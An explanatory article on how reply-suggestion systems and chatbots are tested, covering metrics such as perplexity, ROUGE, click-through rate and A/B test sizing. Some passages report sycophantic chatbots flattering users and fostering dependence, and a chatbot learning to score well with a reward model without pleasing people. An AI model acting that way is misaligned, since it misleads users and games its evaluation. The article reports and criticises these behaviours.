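# How widely used chatbots and reply-suggestion systems are evaluated

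## What reply-suggestion systems and chatbots are, and how a release is tested

Reply-suggestion systems and chatbots both produce conversational text. A reply-suggestion system, also known as smart reply, shows a few short answers beneath an incoming email or chat message, and the user can send one with a tap. A chatbot converses with the user, either as an assistant that answers questions and helps with tasks or as a companion. Both serve millions of people. Before a company changes the model behind one of them, it usually tests the new version in several stages, starting with scores on stored data and ending with experiments on live users.

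### Two products, two ideas of a good result

Suppose a colleague writes, "Want to meet up for lunch?" *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019), a paper on the suggestions in Microsoft's messaging service Skype, gives "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" as a useful set of answers. The user taps one of them, or ignores all three and types. A good suggestion is a reply the user would have been willing to send. According to *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the feature is meant to save typing, so the ideal measures are the time saved and the click-through rate (CTR), which is how often users who see suggestions choose one.

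Some of these systems choose from a response set, a fixed and filtered list of replies, while others write each reply from scratch. A company can check a fixed list before release, but nobody can read in advance everything that a generating model might write. Gmail's feature has moved towards individually written replies. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had renamed its Smart Replies "Suggested Replies" and fitted them more closely to the user's tone. Google tells users that they can edit a suggestion before sending it, so a tap on one may be only the start of a reply.

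*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a conversation in which a user tells the chatbot XiaoIce that he is nervous because his company wants him to sing in a competition. XiaoIce asks about his singing, encourages him, moves on to talking about a pop star, plays a song and offers to remind him when concert tickets go on sale. The conversation was good if it as a whole, rather than any single reply, served the user, which could mean that he felt better, heard a song he liked or got to bed on time.

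Developers measure assistants and companions differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots, states that users expect an assistant to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless, whereas a social chatbot is supposed to be engaging and human-like. Developers therefore usually evaluate companions by engagement, meaning how often, how long or how much people use them. Engagement does not necessarily measure whether people benefit from that use.

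A handful of systems supply most of the published evidence:

- Gmail Smart Reply began in Google's Inbox email app, where Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, described it, and reached Gmail proper in 2017, according to VentureBeat.
- Microsoft offered suggested replies in Skype, which it shut down in May 2025, and added them to its email program Outlook in 2018.
- XiaoIce is a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014.
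- Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, reported experiments on it.
- ChatGPT is OpenAI's general assistant, with 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 by the company's count, which IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) relayed.
- Meta's AI characters are chatbots that users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

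### Why testing them is hard

Most messages have more than one acceptable answer. If the colleague who wrote about lunch once got the reply "Sure, where?", a test that compares suggestions with that stored reply will give "What time?" a lower score, though many users would happily send it. The problem grows as conversations become longer and less constrained. Irvine and colleagues reject such comparisons altogether for companion chatbots because they may penalise creative and interesting responses. How often people use a reply is not a safe guide to whether it should be suggested, either. Kannan and colleagues wanted to keep replies such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" off users' screens, however common they might be in real email.

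The messages are also private. Google's engineers could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences that occurred across many users, and they acknowledged that this made the model's quality harder to check. At Skype, nobody could read the training messages at all, so Deb and colleagues crowdsourced a separate set of 2,000 messages for human judges to read. This solves the privacy problem, but messages gathered for a test may differ from those people send each other.

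Whether a suggested reply is appropriate also depends on context. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021), a study of email suggestions by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, gives the example of a supervisor who sends round a presentation and asks what you thought of it. "It was terrible" is a grammatical and relevant answer, but probably not one you would want to send to a supervisor. One person interviewed for the study would open an email with "Hi" to a parent but not to a boss. Click counts are poor at catching such problems because a user who finds a suggestion inappropriate and types something else leaves much the same record as a user who never looked at it.

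With chatbots, part of the context is stored in the user's account. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini paste identical questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the underlying models without any memory of a user. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. The study covered only 13 questions, and personalisation may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product can differ from the underlying model in other ways. Whatever the cause, the answers in the test differ somewhat from those users get.

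The hardest problem is that people can like an answer that does them no good. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 participants in which even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions. The study's 2025 preprint reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. This evidence suggests that a test asking people which answer they prefer would tend to favour the more sycophantic model. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) traces the problem to developers collecting preferences one session at a time, which rewards answers that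 feel supportive in the moment.

Long use does not prove that a chatbot benefits its users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained, more intensive use was associated with lower well-being later. The associations were small, and a study of this kind cannot rule out that something else caused both, but the finding is a reason to measure engagement and well-being separately. Prolonging a conversation can also reduce later engagement. Zhou and colleagues note that a chatbot can keep a conversation going by repeatedly asking what the user means, but that few users will come back to such a bot.

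### The usual order of work

Companies describe their procedures in different terms, but they generally start with offline scores, then have people rate the system's output, run safety tests, try the system in a small live experiment, decide whether to release it, and monitor it. This order makes economic sense because the tests that expose no users come first. The stages overlap, and developers return to earlier ones whenever a new version does worse than expected.

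An offline metric is any score computed on stored data without a user seeing the output. Developers train the model on one part of the data, the training data, and hold back another, the test data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without being able to handle new ones. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of their message-reply pairs for training, 10% for testing, and the remaining 10%, the validation data, for choices made during development. For the part of Smart Reply that decides whether to offer suggestions at all, Google's team tested only on messages that had arrived later than the training messages, since a released system always handles messages newer than those it was trained on. Offline metrics show whether the new version does better than the old one on known cases, but not how users would react to its replies.

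Human ratings fill part of that gap. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. This method tests whether readers judge the new answers to be better, but it gives little idea of how an answer affects the person who asked for it, because the rater is usually reading someone else's conversation and has no stake in it.

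Human judgement is also slow and expensive, and developers have built two kinds of automatic substitute. A reward model is a model that they train on people's preferences to give an answer a score. In the common version, which Nie and colleagues also use, the scores translate into a probability. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

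1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose score higher. The same reward model can then help to train the chatbot, but using it to test that chatbot is risky, because the chatbot may have learned to produce answers that score well but that people don't like. The other substitute, an LLM judge, is a large language model given written instructions for grading another model's answers, for instance on whether they refuse a harmless request. It is quick to set up and its instructions are easy to change, but it grades only what they cover.

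Safety tests check whether the system can produce something harmful, either because a user tries to make it do so or because the situation is delicate. They include red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave. At Meta, a new character model has to pass both automated evaluation and a red-team review before it goes to users. In systems with a response set, much of the safety work consists of removing unsuitable responses from the set. Safety tests miss harms that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety tests able to block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and so did not check whether a model was bad for users with no ill intent.

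Live users get the new version only after this, in an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to a test group, which gets the new version, or a control group, which keeps the current one, and compares how the groups behave. Random assignment balances everything else that might affect the outcome, such as age, habits or the time of year, so any difference between the groups comes from either the new version or chance. Results from separate experiments do not compare well because this balance holds only within each experiment. Irvine and colleagues report only the change relative to the control group, because Chai's user population shifted from one test to the next.

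That relative change is the lift:

lift = 100 × (test group's average ÷ control group's average − 1).

If the click-through rate is 10% in the control group and 10.5% in the test group, the lift is 5%, although the rate is only half a percentage point higher. Readers who mistake lift for a percentage-point increase will overestimate many published effects.

Two groups of people never behave exactly alike, so some difference will appear even between identical versions. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than 5% of cases. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), a study of online advertising, tests this by repeatedly shuffling the labels "test" and "control" among the observations and counting how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A significant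 difference may still be unimportant, because with enough users even a trivial lift becomes significant. A company that makes twenty comparisons between identical versions should also expect about one false alarm at the 5% level.

An A/B test shows whether the new version changes what users do. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues, all at Meta, treat it as the decision standard for engagement, but they can run only a limited number of tests because each takes up user traffic and, in the programme they describe, seven days. They therefore use offline scores to choose which candidates to test live, then decide based on the live results. Those results cover only what the company measures, over the days it measures it. A test can also miss rare failures. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that it will affect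 anyone in a group of 10,000, the minimum size in Chai's longer experiments. The same fault would affect some 12,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Developers have to weigh all these results together when deciding whether to release an update, and they can't reduce that judgement to a metric. They must decide how much extra engagement would justify a small rise in wrongful refusals, or whether a tester's unease outweighs a favourable experiment. OpenAI had to weigh testers' unease against favourable experiments in April 2025, when it was considering an update to ChatGPT. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

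After release, companies track usage, ratings and complaints to check whether the system behaves among all its users as it did in the tests, and they can withdraw a version. But once everyone has the new model, companies have no control group, so they can't easily distinguish the model's effects from those of the season or the news. Complaints also come only from people who notice a problem, and a user whom the chatbot flatters has little reason to complain.

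## Testing suggested replies against past messages

A mail service already holds millions of messages its users received, along with the replies they sent. In an offline test, developers hide the replies, run the system on the messages and measure how close its suggestions come to what people wrote. Kannan and colleagues tested Gmail's Smart Reply this way in 2016, part by part, and later teams at Google and Microsoft used variants of the method. How well the scores predict whether users will tap a suggestion is much less certain.

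### Deciding whether to suggest anything

Many emails need no reply, or need one too long to suggest. Kannan and colleagues give the example of a newsletter that contains the line "Where do you want to go today?" Several short answers would fit, but hardly anyone would want to send one. Smart Reply therefore starts with a triggering model, which estimates the probability that the user will answer a message from a phone. The system looks for replies only if that probability is above a threshold.

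The engineers took their labels from what users had done. Messages that someone had answered from a mobile device were positive examples, and unanswered messages were negative ones. They trained the model on the earlier 80% of the messages and tested it on the later 20%. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of answered messages that the model correctly lets through against the share of unanswered ones that it lets through by mistake. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning:

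AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen answered message scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswered one.

Smart Reply's triggering model, which decides whether to suggest replies to an email, had an AUC of 0.854, where random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This means that, given one past email that was answered and one that wasn't, the model ranked the answered one higher about 85 times out of 100.

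AUC measures how well the model sorts messages across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many messages will get suggestions. In the released system, 11% did. Kannan and colleagues noted that setting the threshold slightly too low could be worthwhile, because an unused suggestion is only a small inconvenience to the user. The labels are also only a rough guide to which messages should get suggestions. By the paper's description, a message counts as a positive example whether somebody typed three careful paragraphs on a phone in reply or just "Thanks!"

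### Predicting the reply

The second model reads the incoming message and gives any possible reply a probability, word by word. Perplexity measures how much probability it gives to the replies people really sent:

perplexity = exp(−(1/W) × Σ ln P(reply | message)).

The sum runs over all the test pairs, and W is the total number of words in their replies. Suppose the test consists of a single two-word reply, and the model gives the first word a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/16. The whole reply then has a probability of 1/64, and the perplexity is √64 = 8, as if the model were choosing between eight equally likely words each time. Smart Reply's perplexity was 17.0. An older type of model, an n-gram model that predicted each word from at most the four before it, had a perplexity of 31.4 on the same replies.

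Perplexity rewards a model for expecting the exact words of the stored reply. If the user wrote "Sounds good", a model earns nothing for having thought "Sounds great" likely. Nor does the score reflect what Smart Reply had to do, which was to choose from a fixed response set rather than write freely. Kannan and colleagues therefore added a ranking test. They took messages whose true reply was in the response set, had the model score every reply in the set, and noted where the true one came in the resulting order. Two measures summarise those ranks over N messages:

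mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) × Σ (1/rank)

precision at K = (number of messages whose true reply is in the top K) / N.

If the true replies to three messages rank 1st, 4th and 20th, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20)/3 = 0.43. Precision at 10 is 2/3, because two of the three replies are in the top ten. If the second reply dropped from 4th place to 10th, the mean reciprocal rank would fall to 0.38, while precision at 10 would stay the same. Mean reciprocal rank gives most weight to the top of the list. Moving a reply from second place to first raises the score about as much as moving it from the far end of the list to second. The name "precision at 10" can mislead, because search engineers often use "precision at K" to mean the share of the top K results that are relevant.

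| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Most frequent replies first | 0.155 | 0.321 | 0.368 |
| Simple model that ignores word order | 0.197 | 0.345 | 0.425 |
| Smart Reply | 0.267 | 0.483 | 0.579 |

The baseline for Smart Reply is the second row, which ranks replies by frequency and ignores the incoming message. Even so, the true reply was among its top ten for almost a third of messages. Smart Reply raised that to just under half, though users see only three suggestions. The remaining cases aren't necessarily failures, since the replies ranked above the true one may have been just as good.

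Scoring the whole response set for every email would have been too slow, so Google's released system searches only the most promising part of it. Google's engineers also tested this shortcut on a sample of stored messages. It found the same best reply as a full search for 93% to 99% of the messages, depending on how wide they made the search.

A year later, Google replaced the model with a much faster one and tested it differently. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) mixed each true reply with 99 others chosen at random and counted how often the model ranked the true one first. The best model did so 52% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. This result isn't comparable to the 2016 results, because picking a reply out of 100 is far easier than picking it out of a response set of many thousands. The paper also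 split about 300 million message-reply pairs at random, which made the test easier because the test emails were no newer than the training emails.

Henderson and colleagues write that this score correlated with the quality they saw in live experiments, but they give no figure. They also report that an early version of the new system got only 67% as many clicks per showing as the old one, partly because it favoured long and overly specific replies. They traced this preference to training, in which the model learned to tell true replies from randomly drawn ones. Common replies turn up often in a random draw, so the model learned to avoid them. The offline test also used randomly chosen wrong answers, so it was probably poor at revealing this fault.

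### Scoring only what users would see

Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes a sentence while the user is typing it, exposed another weakness of perplexity. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, scored candidate models both by perplexity and by a measure closer to the product:

ExactMatch at N = the share of N-word suggestions identical to the next N words the user typed.

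The researchers first set each model's confidence threshold so that all the models made suggestions equally often. Otherwise a model could have scored higher by making suggestions only when its confidence was very high.

The two measures ranked different models first. The largest of four models had a log perplexity of 2.90, against 3.26 for the smallest. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 18 and 26, a wide gap. But the two models' overall ExactMatch scores were close, at 67.7% and 67.0%, and a third model, with a log perplexity of 3.13, beat both with 68.3%. On five-word suggestions the largest model led the smallest by 12 points, though most suggestions are shorter. Chen and colleagues suspect that perplexity improved mostly where the model's confidence was low, and Smart Compose shows no suggestion in those cases. The largest model also took about four times as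 long as the smallest to produce a suggestion, a serious drawback when the text has to appear between keystrokes.

The same paper reports both ExactMatch and clicks for one change. Google blended the general model with a small model of each user's own writing, after trying different mixtures offline. Once the blended model was in use, the team observed relative gains of 10% in ExactMatch and about 6% in the click-through rate. One example can't show how closely the two measures usually move together.

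### Microsoft's check against clicks

To find out which offline scores deserve most trust, Zhang and colleagues compared several with the click-through rate of a live product. In a pilot study, they deployed an English reply-suggestion system, collected millions of user interactions and calculated Pearson's correlation between the click-through rate and each score. This correlation is 1 if two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The scores included mean reciprocal rank, precision at 1, perplexity, and two measures of shared wording called BLEU and ROUGE.

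A weighted version of ROUGE came out highest, and Zhang and colleagues recommended it:

weighted ROUGE = ROUGE-1/6 + ROUGE-2/3 + ROUGE-3/2.

ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-3 runs of three. In the form they used, known as F1, each is

ROUGE-n = 2 × (n-word sequences in common) / (n-word sequences in the suggestion + n-word sequences in the true reply).

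ROUGE-3 is usually the smallest of the three scores because long sequences match less often than single words, and the weights compensate for this. Combining the scores also makes the result more stable, since a single ROUGE score can change sharply when a short reply gains or loses one word. Users see three suggestions and need only one, so the method scores all three and keeps the highest score.

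Suppose someone is asked "Can you meet on Friday?" and answers "Yes I can meet on Friday". The system had suggested "Yes I can", "Sure, Friday works" and "Sorry, no". The first suggestion has all three of its words in common with the true reply, both of its word pairs, and its one run of three:

- ROUGE-1 = 2 × 3/(3 + 6) = 0.67
- ROUGE-2 = 2 × 2/(2 + 5) = 0.57
- ROUGE-3 = 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.40

The weighted score is 0.67/6 + 0.57/3 + 0.40/2, or about 0.50. "Sure, Friday works" shares only one word with the true reply and scores 0.04, while "Sorry, no" scores 0. The set therefore scores 0.50, the highest of the three.

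Zhang and colleagues did not publish the correlation itself, so "highest" could mean 0.9 or 0.3. The paper also doesn't say how many versions of the system the comparison covered, which matters more than the number of interactions. Millions of interactions make each click-through rate precise, but a correlation over a handful of versions would still be weak evidence.

In a second Microsoft paper, *Language Scaling for Universal Suggested Replies Model*, Ying, Bajaj and colleagues (2021) describe a single Outlook model built to replace separate models for five languages. They also preferred weighted ROUGE because it had correlated more strongly with their live measures, again without giving a figure. But they published offline scores for the old and new models together with the results of a two-week A/B test, so readers can make a small check of their own. The table gives the relative changes,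 and those in the offline scores are calculated from the published values. A change in clicks is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Language | Weighted ROUGE | Mean reciprocal rank | Click-through rate | p-value for clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +8.0% | +2.2% | +4.2% | 0.02 |
| Portuguese | +2.0% | −5.2% | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| French | −2.8% | −9.5% | −3.5% | 0.16 |
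| Italian | +9.1% | +26.8% | −3.6% | 0.45 |
| German | −3.2% | +1.8% | +2.8% | 0.51 |

ROUGE and clicks moved in the same direction in Spanish and French, but in opposite directions in Italian and German. Only the Spanish change in clicks is statistically significant, so these results can't refute the claim that ROUGE tracks clicks, and they do little to support it. Mean reciprocal rank, which Ying and colleagues trusted less, moved in the same direction as clicks in three languages.

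### How the finding travelled

Researchers outside the large companies have neither the emails nor the clicks. Zhang and colleagues gave them a substitute for the emails with MRS, a public dataset of messages and replies in ten languages, taken from Reddit comments. It has almost 49 million pairs in English but only about half a million in Russian, plus a response set of roughly 31,000 to 45,000 replies for each language. Reddit users mostly write to strangers in public, which is very different from answering a colleague. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the data directly in a product.

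In *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply* (2023), Towle and Zhou justified using weighted ROUGE by saying it was well correlated with click-through rate, citing the pilot study by Zhang and colleagues. They gave the same justification in *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* (2023), which reports a relevance score on Reddit data 17.9% higher than that of the best earlier method. Neither paper includes a test on live users. The only evidence that a better score means more clicks is therefore an unpublished number from one English-language system at Microsoft, applied to other models and a different kind of conversation. The improvement may well be real, but it can't be used to calculate how many more suggestions people would tap.

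### What a stored reply cannot show

The best-known problem with word overlap is that it doesn't measure meaning. In the Friday example, "Sure, Friday works" would have served the user at least as well as "Yes I can", but it scored less than a tenth as much. "I can not meet on Friday" means the opposite of the true reply and would have scored 0.46. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap has known limitations. Comparing the suggestion with the incoming message instead wouldn't help. Strope and Kurzweil (2017) report in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* that their system could find fitting replies that contained none of the email's keywords or their synonyms.

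Some of this unfairness cancels out when scores are averaged over many thousands of messages, because it affects every model, but not when one model tends to use different wording from another. An average can also hide bad failures. On the English part of MRS, a model that writes its own replies scored 0.054, against 0.033 for one that chooses from a response set, and human judges who compared 500 examples also preferred it. Yet when a commenter envied somebody's free stickers, the same model answered "I'm so sorry" three times in a row.

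Users see a set of suggestions, but perplexity, mean reciprocal rank and precision at K all score one reply at a time. If "I'll be there" is the most likely answer, "I will be there" is probably the next most likely, and a model can rank both highly without giving the user a real choice. Smart Reply had a separate step to remove such near-duplicates, and live tests showed that this step mattered. Scoring only the best of three suggestions partly solves the problem offline, since three versions of the same answer have only one real chance of matching.

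Towle and Zhou added a measure called Self-ROUGE, which compares each suggestion with the other two, so that a lower score means a more varied set. When their system picked the three best replies individually instead of as a set, Self-ROUGE on Reddit data rose from 2.4 to 19.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the relevance score fell from 2.40 to 2.02. They point out that variety alone is not enough, because random replies would also be varied. Self-ROUGE also measures only overlap in wording, so "No, thanks" and "I'd rather not" would count as different answers because they have no words in common.

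Developers could resolve many of these cases by reading the messages on which a model scored badly, but privacy rules generally prevent this. Google encrypted the mail it used for both versions of Smart Reply, and nobody working on Smart Compose could look at the underlying emails. Ying and colleagues processed Outlook's messages under the same restriction. An engineer who sees a low score therefore can't easily tell whether the suggestions were bad, whether they were good but worded differently, or whether an earlier step, such as removing quoted text, damaged the data.

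Privacy also limits which tests are possible. Microsoft had to keep French, German and Italian mail in Europe, and Spanish, Portuguese and English mail in North America, so its engineers trained the shared Outlook model in one region and then moved it to the next. They had no real message-reply pairs in Chinese, Japanese, Dutch, Czech or Hungarian, so they chose between models by testing them on machine-translated English emails, which may poorly reflect how people write in those languages.

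### Scoring replies written for one person

A stored reply is an even weaker standard when a system writes in the user's own style, as Gmail's newer suggestions are meant to. Many replies could then have the right content but not suit the sender. *PREF* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate personalised text without reference answers, argues that overlap scores correlate poorly with users' judgements of quality in such settings because they ignore who the answer is for.

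Researchers still use these scores, usually alongside others. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) tests generated email replies for eight users with BLEU, a version of ROUGE, and BERTScore. BERTScore compares meaning using a language model's internal representations, so it gives some credit for synonyms. The paper also measures style by describing the generated and actual replies with 20 numerical features and calculating the average squared difference between them. This can detect a reply in the wrong style even when its content is right, but only to the extent that the 20 features capture how a person writes.

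An LLM judge can accept a good reply even if its wording differs from the true reply. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to test small models that run on the user's device and suggest replies in a chosen language or tone. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, gets the incoming message, the proposed reply and the true reply, which the instructions present as one example of a good answer. It returns 1 if the proposal is useful and in the right language, and 0 if not. This score is coarse, since a barely usable reply gets the same 1 as an excellent one.

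The score also depends on the judge. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reports scores from three LLM judges for the same system on a small email-writing test of 27 prompts. Measured against the emails people had actually written, the system scored 0.47, 0.42 and 0.35. All three judges still rated it above the older method it was meant to improve on. Such scores may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions under the same judge, but comparing scores from different papers tells you little.

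LLM judges may be less able to tell whether a reply suits a particular person. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five of them on 403 artificial scenarios in which a user's history should have shaped the answer, and found them unreliable even when they had the full history. When an answer used the history too little, the judges often noticed a problem but concluded that the answer used it too much. People did substantially better than the LLM judges.

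## Testing suggested replies on live users

Once a new version of a reply-suggestion system has done well on stored messages, a company can try it on live users in an A/B test. These tests are the best published evidence because participants are answering their own messages. But companies count taps on suggestions in different ways and rarely publish the underlying rates.

### What the live measures count

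Ying and colleagues used three measures for Outlook:

- click-through rate (CTR) = emails answered with a suggestion ÷ emails that showed suggestions
- usage = emails answered with a suggestion ÷ all emails answered
- characters saved = the average number of characters a user avoids typing by tapping a suggestion.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 110 of them show suggestions. Users send 100 replies, 10 of them by tapping a suggestion. Usage is 10/100, or 10%, and CTR is 10/110, or 9.1%. The two metrics can move in opposite directions. If engineers lower the triggering threshold so that 220 messages show suggestions, and users then send 12 of their 100 replies by tapping, usage rises to 12% while CTR falls to 5.5%, so whether the change looks successful depends on which metric the company reports.

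Papers calculate CTR in different ways. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), which covers suggested opening messages for a chatbot, divides the clicks by the number of individual suggestions shown. With three suggestions under each of the 110 messages, the same 10 taps would give a CTR of 3.0%. The choice of formula matters little within one experiment, as long as both groups see the same number of suggestions, but it makes rates from different papers hard to compare.

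Usage also depends heavily on the setting. Weng, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *OCC*, describe Uber's one-click chat, which offers drivers four replies to a rider's message. They report that 71% of in-app communications between riders and drivers used the suggested replies, compared with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox. Uber's model identified the intent of a message correctly only 76% of the time, but the messages averaged four or five words, most concerned the pick-up, and drivers have good reason not to type.

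### What Gmail's live tests found

Kannan and colleagues considered the share of replies written with Smart Reply, which was 10%, their most important measure of the whole system. Of the suggestions that users tapped, 45% were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third.

These shares depend on both a suggestion's quality and its place on the screen. The first suggestion is the one the model scored highest, but users may also tap it because they see it first. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a bias towards the first position among suggested questions in ByteDance's chatbot Cici. To keep this bias out of their training data, they used only cases in which the user skipped the first suggestion and tapped a later one.

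Kannan and colleagues saw the third position's 20% as support for Smart Reply's diversity step. This step removes suggestions with the same meaning and often puts a refusal in third place if the other two are acceptances. They tested the step more directly by switching it off and showing the three highest-scoring replies, however similar. CTR fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, which in the example above would be a drop from 9.1% to 8.4%. The paper doesn't include the number of accounts in the test or its duration.

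Measuring click-through rate (CTR) requires a careful definition of "shown." Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, but users never saw 22% of them. Some users didn't open the email, read it on the web instead of a phone, or didn't scroll to the bottom. Counting every suggestion the system produces gives a lower CTR than counting only those that appear on screen.

Google used live tests to find and fix faults in a faster successor to Smart Reply. An early version got 67% as many clicks per showing as the old system. This rose to 88% after Henderson and colleagues added a score favouring common replies, and better training brought it to 104%. Two further changes left clicks at 104% but cut the response time from 10% of the old system's to 1%. The engineers ran those last tests only to check that the faster system didn't lose clicks. They published no p-values, so the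 4% advantage over the old system is less certain than the large gains before it.

### The Skype test from start to finish

Deb and colleagues tested whether more varied suggestions would get more clicks. Skype's existing model picked the 15 best candidates from a response set of about 30,000, removed near-duplicates with simple rules, and showed three of the rest. The rules treated "Thanks!" and "Thanks." as the same reply, but they missed many pairs that had the same meaning in different words.

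The new model added a random element that represented the intention behind a reply. For each message, it drew 300 random values, and each produced a vote for one candidate reply. Different values could favour different intentions, such as accepting, declining or asking for a time, so the candidates with the most votes were less likely to be versions of the same answer.

Before the live test, Deb and colleagues had people judge the suggestions for their 2,000 crowd-written messages. At least five judges assessed whether each set of three suggestions included one that was wrong for the message (a defect) and whether at least two meant the same thing (a duplicate). At least four judges had to agree for a verdict, which left about 5% of cases undecided.

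| | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 7.76% | 8.00% |
| Duplicates | 31.66% | 19.94% |

Duplicates fell by more than 200 sets in 2,000, far too many to attribute to chance, while the rise in defects is so small that it may be due to chance. Other settings would have given more variety but with greater drawbacks. When the new model could choose from the whole response set instead of 15 candidates, duplicates fell by 15.71 percentage points rather than 11.72, but defects rose by 3.26 points. That version also took about 99 milliseconds per message, ten times as long as the one the team chose.

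The live test gave the new model to 10% of users for two weeks. Overall, the click rate rose by 4.71%.

| Position of the suggestion | Change in click rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.01% | 0.56 |
| Second | +10.32% | 0.0001 |
| Third | +6.71% | 0.02 |
| All | +4.71% | 0.0003 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the second and third positions. If Skype's taps were spread over the positions as Gmail's were, the first position contributed less than a tenth of it. This is what one would expect if variety caused the gain, because the new model usually kept the old first suggestion and changed the other two. For the lunch invitation, adding "Ok" after "Sure" mostly attracts people who would have been happy with "Sure", while adding "Sorry I can't" can get a tap from someone who would otherwise have had to type. Clicks on the first suggestion didn't noticeably fall, which they should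 have done if the new suggestions had only drawn taps away from it.

The pattern doesn't prove the explanation. The replies in second and third place may have been better in some other way, and the result for the first position is imprecise. Based on its p-value, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 4%. Gmail's experiment is a cleaner test of variety because the engineers switched off only the diversity step. The two results are in the same direction and similar in size, which makes the explanation fairly convincing. Microsoft gave the new model to all Skype users. Deb and colleagues mention similar gains in Outlook but give no figures.

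### How many users a test needs

Small lifts are hard to detect because most people ignore most suggestions. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users each group needs:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

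Suppose the current CTR is 4% and the company wants to be able to detect a relative lift of 5%. The new rate would be 4.2%, so d is 0.002 and p is 0.041:

n = 2 × 0.041 × 0.959 × 7.84 / 0.002² ≈ 154,000 users per group.

For a lift of 1%, d is 0.0004, and each group needs about 3.8 million users. A lift one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many users because the formula divides by the square of d.

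This calculation assumes one observation per user, but a regular user sees suggestions many times. Those observations aren't independent. Somebody who never taps suggestions will ignore the fiftieth set as well as the first, so the other 49 add little information. Zhou, Lu and Shallah therefore calculate the number of users from how much people differ. Their formula can be written as

k = 2 × V × 7.84 / (m² × d²),

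where m is the average number of times a user sees suggestions, and V is the variance, across users, of each person's taps minus the number the average CTR would predict.

If each user sees 20 sets of suggestions during the test and has the same 4% chance of tapping each time, V is 0.768 and each group needs about 7,500 users to detect the 5% lift. If instead one user in five taps 20% of the time and the rest never do, the CTR is still 4%, but V is 3.2 and each group needs about 31,000 users. A test sized for the first case would have only a quarter of the users needed in the second. At Apple, where Zhou, Lu and Shallah work, one experiment needed four weeks rather than the one week calculated with the standard formula.

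### Outlook's rollout in five languages

Microsoft faced this problem when it tested Outlook's shared model in five languages, with 5% of traffic for each model. The click-through rate changed significantly only in Spanish, where it rose. The other two live measures that Ying and colleagues report make this result harder to interpret.

| Language | Usage | p-value | Characters saved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
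| Spanish | +7.7% | 0.0001 | −0.9% | 0.66 |
| Portuguese | 0.0% | 0.33 | +3.3% | 0.27 |
| French | −3.1% | 0.28 | +5.1% | 0.0495 |
| Italian | −7.6% | 0.15 | +7.0% | 0.06 |
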